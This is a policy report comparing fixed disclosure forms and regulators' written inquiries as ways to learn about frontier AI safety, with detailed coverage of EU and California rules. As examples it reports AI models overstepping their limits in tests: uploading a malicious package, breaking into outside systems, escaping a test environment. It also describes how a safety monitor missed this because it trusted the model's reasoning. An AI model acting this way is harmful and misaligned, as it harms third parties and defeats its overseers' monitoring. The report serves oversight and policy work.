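# Regulators' own questions and fixed disclosure forms as ways to learn about AI safety

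## What the regulator cannot see, and two ways to ask

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI depend on the companies that build it for most of what they know. The companies train the models, run the safety tests and keep the records, and they do much of this before any customer sees the model. A regulator has two main ways to get that information. One is a fixed template, a disclosure form whose fields the rule-maker sets in advance and keeps the same for every company. American state reporting laws mostly work this way. The other is a written inquiry, in which officials write their own questions for one company or a few and can follow up on the answers. In the European Union, such an inquiry can be a request for information (RFI), a formal legal act that usually carries a deadline.

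A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; legislators define the category by computing power, revenue or both. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR traces the idea to its own 2023 proposal and counts twelve companies with such a document. Developers usually also publish a system card with each model they release, reporting on its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer largely decides what both documents cover.

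A regulator can read all of these and still miss a lot. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested one of its internal monitors, which uses a Claude model to review records of other models' work and flag misconduct. The test case was a cybersecurity exercise in which a misconfiguration had given Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions and would likely have missed the incident. Producing that figure required access to the monitor and the full transcripts.

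If a regulator had asked on a form, "Does the developer monitor its models for harmful behaviour, and how?", a truthful answer would have been yes, with a short description of the monitor. If the regulator had asked more precisely for the share of known incidents that the monitor catches, the answer would have been two of the three incidents on which Anthropic tried it. That figure is useful, and a regulator could compare it with other companies' figures if they all counted incidents in the same way.

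The summary "two out of three" would not have explained the miss. Officials would have had to pick out the Mythos 5 incident and ask what the monitor had been shown. Anthropic investigated this. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation, and treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The summary was also generous, because the monitor would probably have missed one of the two incidents it caught if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A regulator can learn the cause of a miss by asking a follow-up question, one whose content depends on an earlier answer. Anthropic published these figures itself, though, and the example doesn't show whether any official would have thought to ask for them.

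### Three layers of missing information

A company knows things about its models and practices that the regulator does not, a gap usually called information asymmetry. With frontier AI, the company also lacks some of the information the regulator wants. So it helps to separate facts the company knows, facts it could find out but has not looked for, and facts nobody yet knows how to measure.

Developers know many things that a regulator cannot see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people working at Google DeepMind, lists information that developers could report to governments, including current and upcoming training runs, the results of internal safety tests, near misses, and occasions when a company's own review procedures failed or went unused. A regulator can learn all of this directly by asking, provided the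 company answers candidly.

Companies do not always volunteer safety information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Outside reviewers fill part of the gap, but on the company's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. A regulator with legal powers does not have to rely on such goodwill.

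Legal powers are less useful for learning facts that the company itself has not looked for. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic began searching its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June whether anything like this had ever happened, the company would presumably have answered, honestly, that it knew of no such case.

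Even the search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. It also conceded that, until it analysed these incidents, it had not been closely tracking "biased reasoning", a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

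Asking reaches this layer indirectly, by making the company look. The fourth incident is a small piece of evidence for this, since the company found the overlooked records while preparing material for an outsider. But officials need to ask about the search itself, because a company that never looked can easily answer a question about what it found. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to keep dangers out of writing, because documents can come up in court, and they quote a legal guide that warns companies about this. The guide is written for businesses in general, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how far AI developers act on it. Anthropic's disclosures are at least one case of a company searching and publishing the result.

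A company can have a gap in its safeguards without intending it or noticing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, drawing on the company's own report. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, which probably made the gap harder to spot. Throughout that period, the company could have answered yes to "Do you have classifiers against biological misuse?" Asking "Which traffic do they not cover, and how did you check?" might have prompted someone to look into it.

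When nobody can yet measure a fact, a company may answer fully and in good faith and the regulator still does not learn what it wanted to know. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The drop is encouraging, but the 33% is hard to interpret because the automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often comparable conditions arise in real use. In every run with a harmful action, the model had also concluded that the situation was in some way fake, which was true of the simulation. A regulator could add a field for this rate to a form, receive an accurate number from every company, and still not know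 whether to worry. Anthropic describes building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour as an open research problem.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Outside reviewers can remain uncertain even when they have access to private information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said only that it was "plausible" that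 those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Officials can still ask how the company reasons about such things, what evidence it relies on and how sure it is. An outsider can judge an argument without being able to measure the danger. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that rating. Developers sometimes disclose doubts themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests as tests more often, than the company believes. Having this in writing helps a regulator judge how far to rely on the company's own risk estimate.

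### Three choices behind a question

Forms and inquiries differ in three separate choices: who writes the questions, whether they go to every company in the same words or to one company in words that fit its case, and whether later questions depend on earlier answers.

System cards, forms and letters differ in who writes the questions. The developer more or less sets its own questions for a system card. A legislature or regulator sets the questions on a form, often long before anyone fills it in. An official writes the questions in a letter with a particular company in mind. The wording matters too, because under a heading such as "describe your safety testing", the company still decides which tests count and so partly writes the question itself.

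A questionnaire sent to several companies shows the other two choices most clearly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI developers on safety, asked whether outside safety tests had taken place before or after "broad internal deployment", roughly the point at which a company's own staff start using a model widely. Companies could tick "before", "partial" or "after", or choose "other" and explain. One answered "partial" and another "after", and these answers are comparable because the wording was identical. The question applied only to companies that had reported outside tests in the previous section, so it depended on an earlier answer, but under a rule the institute had fixed beforehand. With a true follow-up, the institute would respond to "partial" by asking which tests came late and what the company did when the results arrived. The institute cannot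 compel a reply, but a regulator could send the same kind of questionnaire.

| Instrument | Who writes the questions | Same for every company? | Do later questions depend on earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting form | Legislature or regulator, in advance | Yes | No, apart from branches fixed beforehand |
| One-off questionnaire to several companies | Regulator's staff, for the occasion | Yes, within the group | Seldom |
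| Series of follow-up letters | Regulator's staff, with earlier answers in hand | Perhaps the first letter; after that, no | Yes |

Most real arrangements fall between these rows. A regulator might send five companies the same opening letter and then pursue each one separately. A questionnaire repeated every year with few changes gradually becomes a form; the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again includes a company survey. Supervision lies beyond the last row. Officials oversee companies and question them continually, with wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to use it.

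### Models that stay inside the company

Every instrument in the table depends on the regulator knowing which companies to ask, and about which models. The regulator is less likely to know this about a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a released model leaves evidence regardless of what the company discloses, because users complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about it. A model used only internally leaves no such evidence. It may also be riskier than the released version. Developers often work with "helpful-only" models, which they build to comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change code or start training runs.

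A regulator normally has to establish jurisdiction, its legal power over a company or model, before it can compel disclosure and then assess compliance and enforce the rules. But jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power went into the training, what the model can do, what the company uses it for, and whether that use counts as deployment. The company holds all of those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper observe that even a power to obtain code, training data and the model itself on request is of little use to officials who do not know what to request or from whom.

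The public learned of one such model in August 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal Anthropic model that appeared more powerful than the company's best released one and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios got this information from the company's own risk report. If Anthropic had left the model out of the report, the public could not have learned of it from a product on the market.

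Regulators know that Anthropic and OpenAI exist and can write to them without a tip-off, but they don't have a list of the companies' models. A company that trained a powerful system for its own use and sold nothing could remain entirely unknown to them unless an employee spoke up.

Timing is also a problem, because an internal model can go from experiment to daily use without a launch date. Kwon and Casper describe how a company might retrain such a model a little every day and give it new tools, with each change minor by the company's own criteria. If a regulator asked whether the company had "deployed a new model" since the last report, it could truthfully say no.

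A regulator can avoid this problem by attaching a duty to something that happens before release. Casper and colleagues propose that developers register frontier systems with a government body whether or not they will ever release them, with a threshold of computing power or cost to decide which systems qualify. They accept that both are poor proxies for danger, but argue that when the duty is only to register, a badly placed threshold leads to some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the risks. The register has to list models, however, because, as Kwon and Casper note, officials who register only developers learn who is covered but not what those developers run internally.

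A fixed template suits this task better than a letter because every company above the threshold must fill it in, whether or not officials already suspect it of anything. It still relies on each company to count its own computing power honestly. Once a model is on the register, officials can write to its developer and ask about it by name.

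## Designing a fixed template and reading what comes back

A register of models needs only a few fields, and companies have little room to dispute what goes in them. The templates now in use in the European Union and the United States cover much more, from the size of a model to the company's reasons for thinking it safe. Whoever drafts such a form has to choose which facts to ask for, define each field, set the format of the answers, and decide who may read them, when the first report is due, and what triggers an update.

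### Choosing the facts

Drafters usually begin by considering who will use the answers. In the EU, every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market must publish a summary of the model's training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the purpose is to help people, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The fields therefore cover datasets, user data, opt-outs, and web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. A company does not have to state whether it removed legal but hazardous material, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous. Officials concerned with safety will therefore learn little directly from the summaries. But dozens of developers have published completed forms, which are unusually good evidence of what companies do with a mandatory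 template.

The EU collects safety information separately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and it contains two templates. Companies use the Model Documentation Form to record technical facts such as the model's size, training process and energy use. Only developers of the most capable models have to write the second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, in which they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Officials can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

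The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and it prescribes the topics the framework must cover rather than specific facts to disclose. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with 10^26 or more floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the required topics, which include how the company judges its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, whether it brings in outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

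According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. This avoids writing into law a test method that might be obsolete in a year. But it also means that two companies can both comply while describing things that nobody can compare.

### Defining the fields and the format

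The same fact can go on a form as a number, a tick or a paragraph. On the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a company reports how many parameters (the values that training adjusts) its model has. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, gets the number to at least two significant figures. National authorities and companies that build products on the model get only one of eight ranges, the highest being anything above a trillion. The ranges protect a commercial secret while still letting the main supervisor see the figure.

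*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that supporters of data disclosure laws often compare them to nutrition labels. The comparison works only if everyone measures the same thing. Companies report the computation used in training to the AI Office to two significant figures, but until the Commission sets a method, each company describes its own. Companies also choose the example task and hardware when they report the computation a model needs in use. Two companies could therefore report precise figures that differ mainly because one chose a longer task.

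The training-data summary has some of the more careful definitions. A company must list every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, used to train the model. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text (a token is a word or part of a word), the cut-off would be 300 billion. To prevent evasion, the Commission bars companies from splitting a dataset to get under the threshold, and a company that trains on the output of its own unreleased model may also have to describe that model's training data. But a company whose public text came from a hundred datasets of equal size would only have to describe them in general terms, because each would make up just 1% of the total.

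Tick boxes are quick to fill in and easy to count, but they convey almost nothing if their ranges are badly placed. For text, the summary offers three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Two companies in the middle range could therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 in the amount of text they used. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling on broad ranges when the organisation had proposed precise figures. The Commission used broad ranges to protect trade secrets.

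A company can also tick a box truthfully and leave the reader with the wrong impression. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire that grew out of a G7 initiative, has a question about security during testing whose options include "isolated and secure test environments" and "network isolation from external access". Before Anthropic discovered the misconfiguration behind the Mythos 5 incident, it could have ticked both in good faith. The OECD partly makes up for this by adding text fields to many of its lists. For instance, after ticking its methods for finding vulnerabilities, a company describes who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence they need.

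Free-text fields let a company describe its particular model, but they also let it answer in generalities. On the Model Documentation Form, the Commission recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on the reasons for key design choices and 400 on the training process. Its sample answer on the training process describes a model that starts from random values, learns to predict the next word, and then trains on human preferences. That description fits most chatbots, so a company that imitated it closely would fill in the field without telling officials anything specific about its own model.

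One remedy is to ask for raw evidence alongside the description. In the safety chapter of the code, the European Commission has companies supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can then see whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill or because it refused. But five samples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example.

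### Deciding who may read the answers

The EU's three documents have different readers. The training-data summary is public. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Model Documentation Form stays with the company until the AI Office requests particular items. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Companies must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. When officials make a request, they know which facts the company has recorded and in what format, but until then an error in the form can go unnoticed.

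California also divides its reports between the public and the state. Frameworks and transparency reports, which companies publish when they release a model, are open to everyone. Assessments of the risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

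Publishing the answers lets outsiders look for mistakes that a regulator might miss. Competitors can read the answers too, so drafters tend to ask for less detail. In the training-data summary, a company states whether it has licensed data from rights holders and what type of data it is, but does not name the rights holders. It names other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

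### Dates, updates and fines

A deadline can depend on a release, the calendar or an event. The main reports differ as follows.

| Report | First due | Later reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | When the model reaches the EU market | Every six months if further training changes the content, sooner if the change is significant | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
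| EU Model Report | When the model reaches the EU market; the AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days | Every six months for the most capable models, and whenever the safety justification weakens | 3% of annual turnover, for breaches of the AI Act |
| California transparency report | Before or at the release of a new model | With each substantially modified version | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
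| California summary of risk from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | $1 million per violation |

California's $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large.

Fixed reporting dates are easy to enforce. A trigger such as a model being "substantially modified" can bring a report sooner, but the company decides whether the trigger has been met. The gradual daily retraining that Kwon and Casper describe might never meet it. The EU code uses both approaches. Companies update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a near miss, and otherwise every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies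 and access to tools have not changed, and companies largely judge that for themselves too.

Drafters of incident forms have to balance speed against explanation. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the report covers the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Companies that have signed the EU code get two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU fields include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which a company can seldom supply in two days, so the staged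 schedule gives it time to investigate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, a first among American states.

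### How developers filled in the EU summary

The duty to publish the training-data summary began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Hardly any providers complied in the first few months. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

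The number of published summaries rose around the enforcement date. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for the first week of August. It comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that includes two of the three researchers who did the January search. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 developers, along with 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary and lacked one. Four developers, including IBM, appeared only on the list of missing summaries. The prospect of fines probably explains part of the increase, although companies also released many new models during the year. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that in August the Commission contacted developers that had not published the form.

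Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on 242 points, which feed into one mark for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). Of the 64 summaries that the lab had graded by December, all those from OpenAI and Anthropic got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's two did slightly better, with a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. One summary from the French developer Pleias got an A+ for both, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its Apertus model. So a willing developer can fill in the form well, although these two may have less to keep secret than the market leaders.

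The low marks reflect some plain omissions. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no company had listed the websites it crawled, even though the template calls for the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used, so readers could not tell which pages were in the training data. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which makes them hard for site owners to block. Other answers were noncommittal. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

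These two kinds of failure require different amounts of work from a regulator. An official needs no technical judgment to see that a list of domains is missing, and can make the same demand of every company. Much of a fixed template's value is that companies know in advance what they must disclose and officials have little room to treat them differently. If a company answers with "may use", somebody has to decide how much detail it should have given. Outside graders also have trouble telling whether a clear and complete answer is true.

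Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full list of sources does not explain why a company included them, and that documentation written afterwards turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story. He finds similar vagueness under California's training-data law, which has twelve categories. OpenAI's disclosure under that law names broad types of source, such as public internet material and licensed data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers rate developers on how much they disclose. In December 2025 the researchers found that the composition of training data remained among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire the data.

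### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

AI companies wrote their safety frameworks without a common form, each with its own structure and vocabulary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore had to impose a set of questions afterwards in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored twelve frameworks on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and organising responsibility for them.

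Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. Stelling and colleagues set an aspirational standard, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median of 18%.

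Asking the same questions of every framework exposed gaps that are easy to miss when reading the frameworks one at a time. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Fixed criteria also make changes easier to track. For example, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

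The scores measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI committed to sharing its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scores also call for caution because the researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, and because Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. The ranking also depends on the questions. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which rates more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. If a regulator began to score frameworks this way, companies could raise their scores just by adding the right sentences.

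### Fields that go out of date

A template covers only what its drafters thought of. Few people drafting a form in 2025 would have added a field for whether a company's safety monitor reads the model's written reasoning, yet that was much of the reason Anthropic's monitor did so badly on the Mythos 5 incident. In the EU Model Report, a company describes the limitations of its safeguards and could mention the problem there if it had already discovered it. The European Commission also included an open section on developments that change the overall risk, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. A company can use these sections to report a surprise, but it can also easily leave it out.

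The rules on who must report also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They recommend a review about every two years so that companies can plan ahead, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. California's technology department must reconsider the state's definitions every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

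Regular revision makes it harder to compare answers across years. The OECD's version 2 has boxes for AI agents that act on their own and for the risks of several agents interacting. Both are sensible topics in 2026, but each time drafters add or change such a field, the comparison over time has to start again. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping a small core of fields constant and revising the rest.

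### Reporting on internally used models

Existing forms are least detailed about models that companies use internally. In the EU Model Report, a company describes how it uses the model, including in developing and overseeing other models. In California, it summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither set of rules specifies which facts these reports should include, and they propose a list covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

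Charnock and colleagues begin by redefining internal deployment. They include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Many researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, a company could not take a model off the report by releasing a version of it.

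Several of the proposed fields are specific enough for answers to be compared. A company would report what share of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to models doing privileged work, averaged over the previous month. It would also report whether those models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell from 80% to 20% in a year, officials would have an early sign that people were losing track of the work and good reason to ask for an explanation. Other fields, such as which safeguards are in place, are open questions that invite the same general answers as existing forms. A question about stress tests is more promising because it asks whether the company has tried to get the model to consistently fool its monitors.

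Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and news that one developer had shifted heavily towards automated research might push its rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would therefore limit public disclosure to summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest that companies report scores on two public benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the most capable models may be close to the maximum on both, in which case the scores would soon stop showing progress.

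## Sending a written inquiry

A form like the one Charnock and colleagues propose might show officials that human review of a company's training changes had collapsed, but they would have to write to the company to learn why. Before sending the letter, they need to find a legal power that covers the question, define its purpose and choose the recipients, and they often talk to the companies informally first. Afterwards, they handle requests for more time and claims of confidentiality, follow up on the answers, and escalate if a company does not cooperate.

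The European Commission's AI Office took AI developers through most of these steps for the first time in the second half of 2026. American officials have been asking AI companies formal questions since 2023, under quite different rules.

### Finding the power and fixing the purpose

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. Officials can use the first kind of request to collect a completed form, such as the Model Documentation Form, and the second to ask their own questions.

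Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials therefore have to decide on the purpose before they send a request. This is easy when a model poses systemic risk, because its developer must assess and reduce those risks, and most questions about dangerous behaviour bear on that duty. Other providers have fewer duties, so the Commission can justify fewer questions to them.

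The incidents of summer 2026 were a harder case because they happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such tests out of the Commission's reach. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

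If the lawyers are right, a company might refuse to explain what went wrong in a test, although it would still be accountable for the same model once it was on the European market. Officials could make a refusal less likely by linking each question to a duty that plainly applies. For instance, they could ask how the company revised its risk assessment of a released model after the incident.

A provider that ignores a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets that maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so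 it does not have to prove a deliberate lie.

A company may have its lawyers answer for it, but it remains fully responsible for what they write. The people who know how a safety monitor works are rarely the ones authorised to sign a reply to the Commission, so mistakes can arise as the answer is passed along, and the company is responsible for those too.

### Choosing recipients and talking first

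The Commission can send Article 91 requests only to providers of general-purpose AI models, and it has to know that a provider exists. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, lists several new sources of leads in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The Commission may also request information that the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, needs for its own tasks, if the panel substantiates the need.

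Article 91 also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending a formal request. Officials can use it to learn what records the company keeps and what it calls them, so that they don't send a question that nobody at the company can answer as written.

Informal contact strongly influenced which companies got a letter in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or replied to informal questions. Companies therefore have a reason to talk to the AI Office before it sends a formal request.

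This approach saves work on both sides, but it has drawbacks. The fines in Article 101 apply to formal requests, so a company probably can't be fined for a vague answer in a conversation. The answers are also somewhat harder to compare, because officials will have put the questions to one company in a meeting and to another in a letter. Officials also started with the companies they knew least about, which left the best-known developers for later.

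### Deadlines and business secrets

The Commission sets the deadline for each request. Article 91 contains no minimum deadline and no rule on extensions, so a company that wants more time has to persuade the officials handling its case. They have good reason to grant it if the answer requires a search. Anthropic's first search of its old test records took at most nine days and missed the fourth incident, so a regulator that set a ten-day deadline would probably have received the same incomplete list. The Commission could set two deadlines, an early one for what the company already knows and a later one for what it has to look up.

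Article 91 has no exception for business secrets, so a company normally has to hand over the information and mark what it considers confidential. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers proceedings that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests.

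Under this regulation, the Commission may not disclose business secrets obtained for such proceedings, except by giving the company under investigation limited access. It can require companies to identify the exact passages they consider secret. The company under investigation gets every document the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with secrets blacked out. In most cases only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not pass on its contents. Anyone who volunteers documents accepts that the company under investigation may access them on these terms. A rival developer or a customer with useful evidence might therefore prefer to wait for a formal request.

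None of these rules directly governs the first letter. But a company that receives one knows its reply may end up in such a file, so it will probably mark its secrets from the start.

### The EU's requests of 2026

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Until then, he writes, it had supervised providers very cooperatively. The letters showed that it now expected companies to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted the required documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

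Virkkunen confirmed the requests publicly two days later. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers secure their models and the buildings that house them, mainly to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

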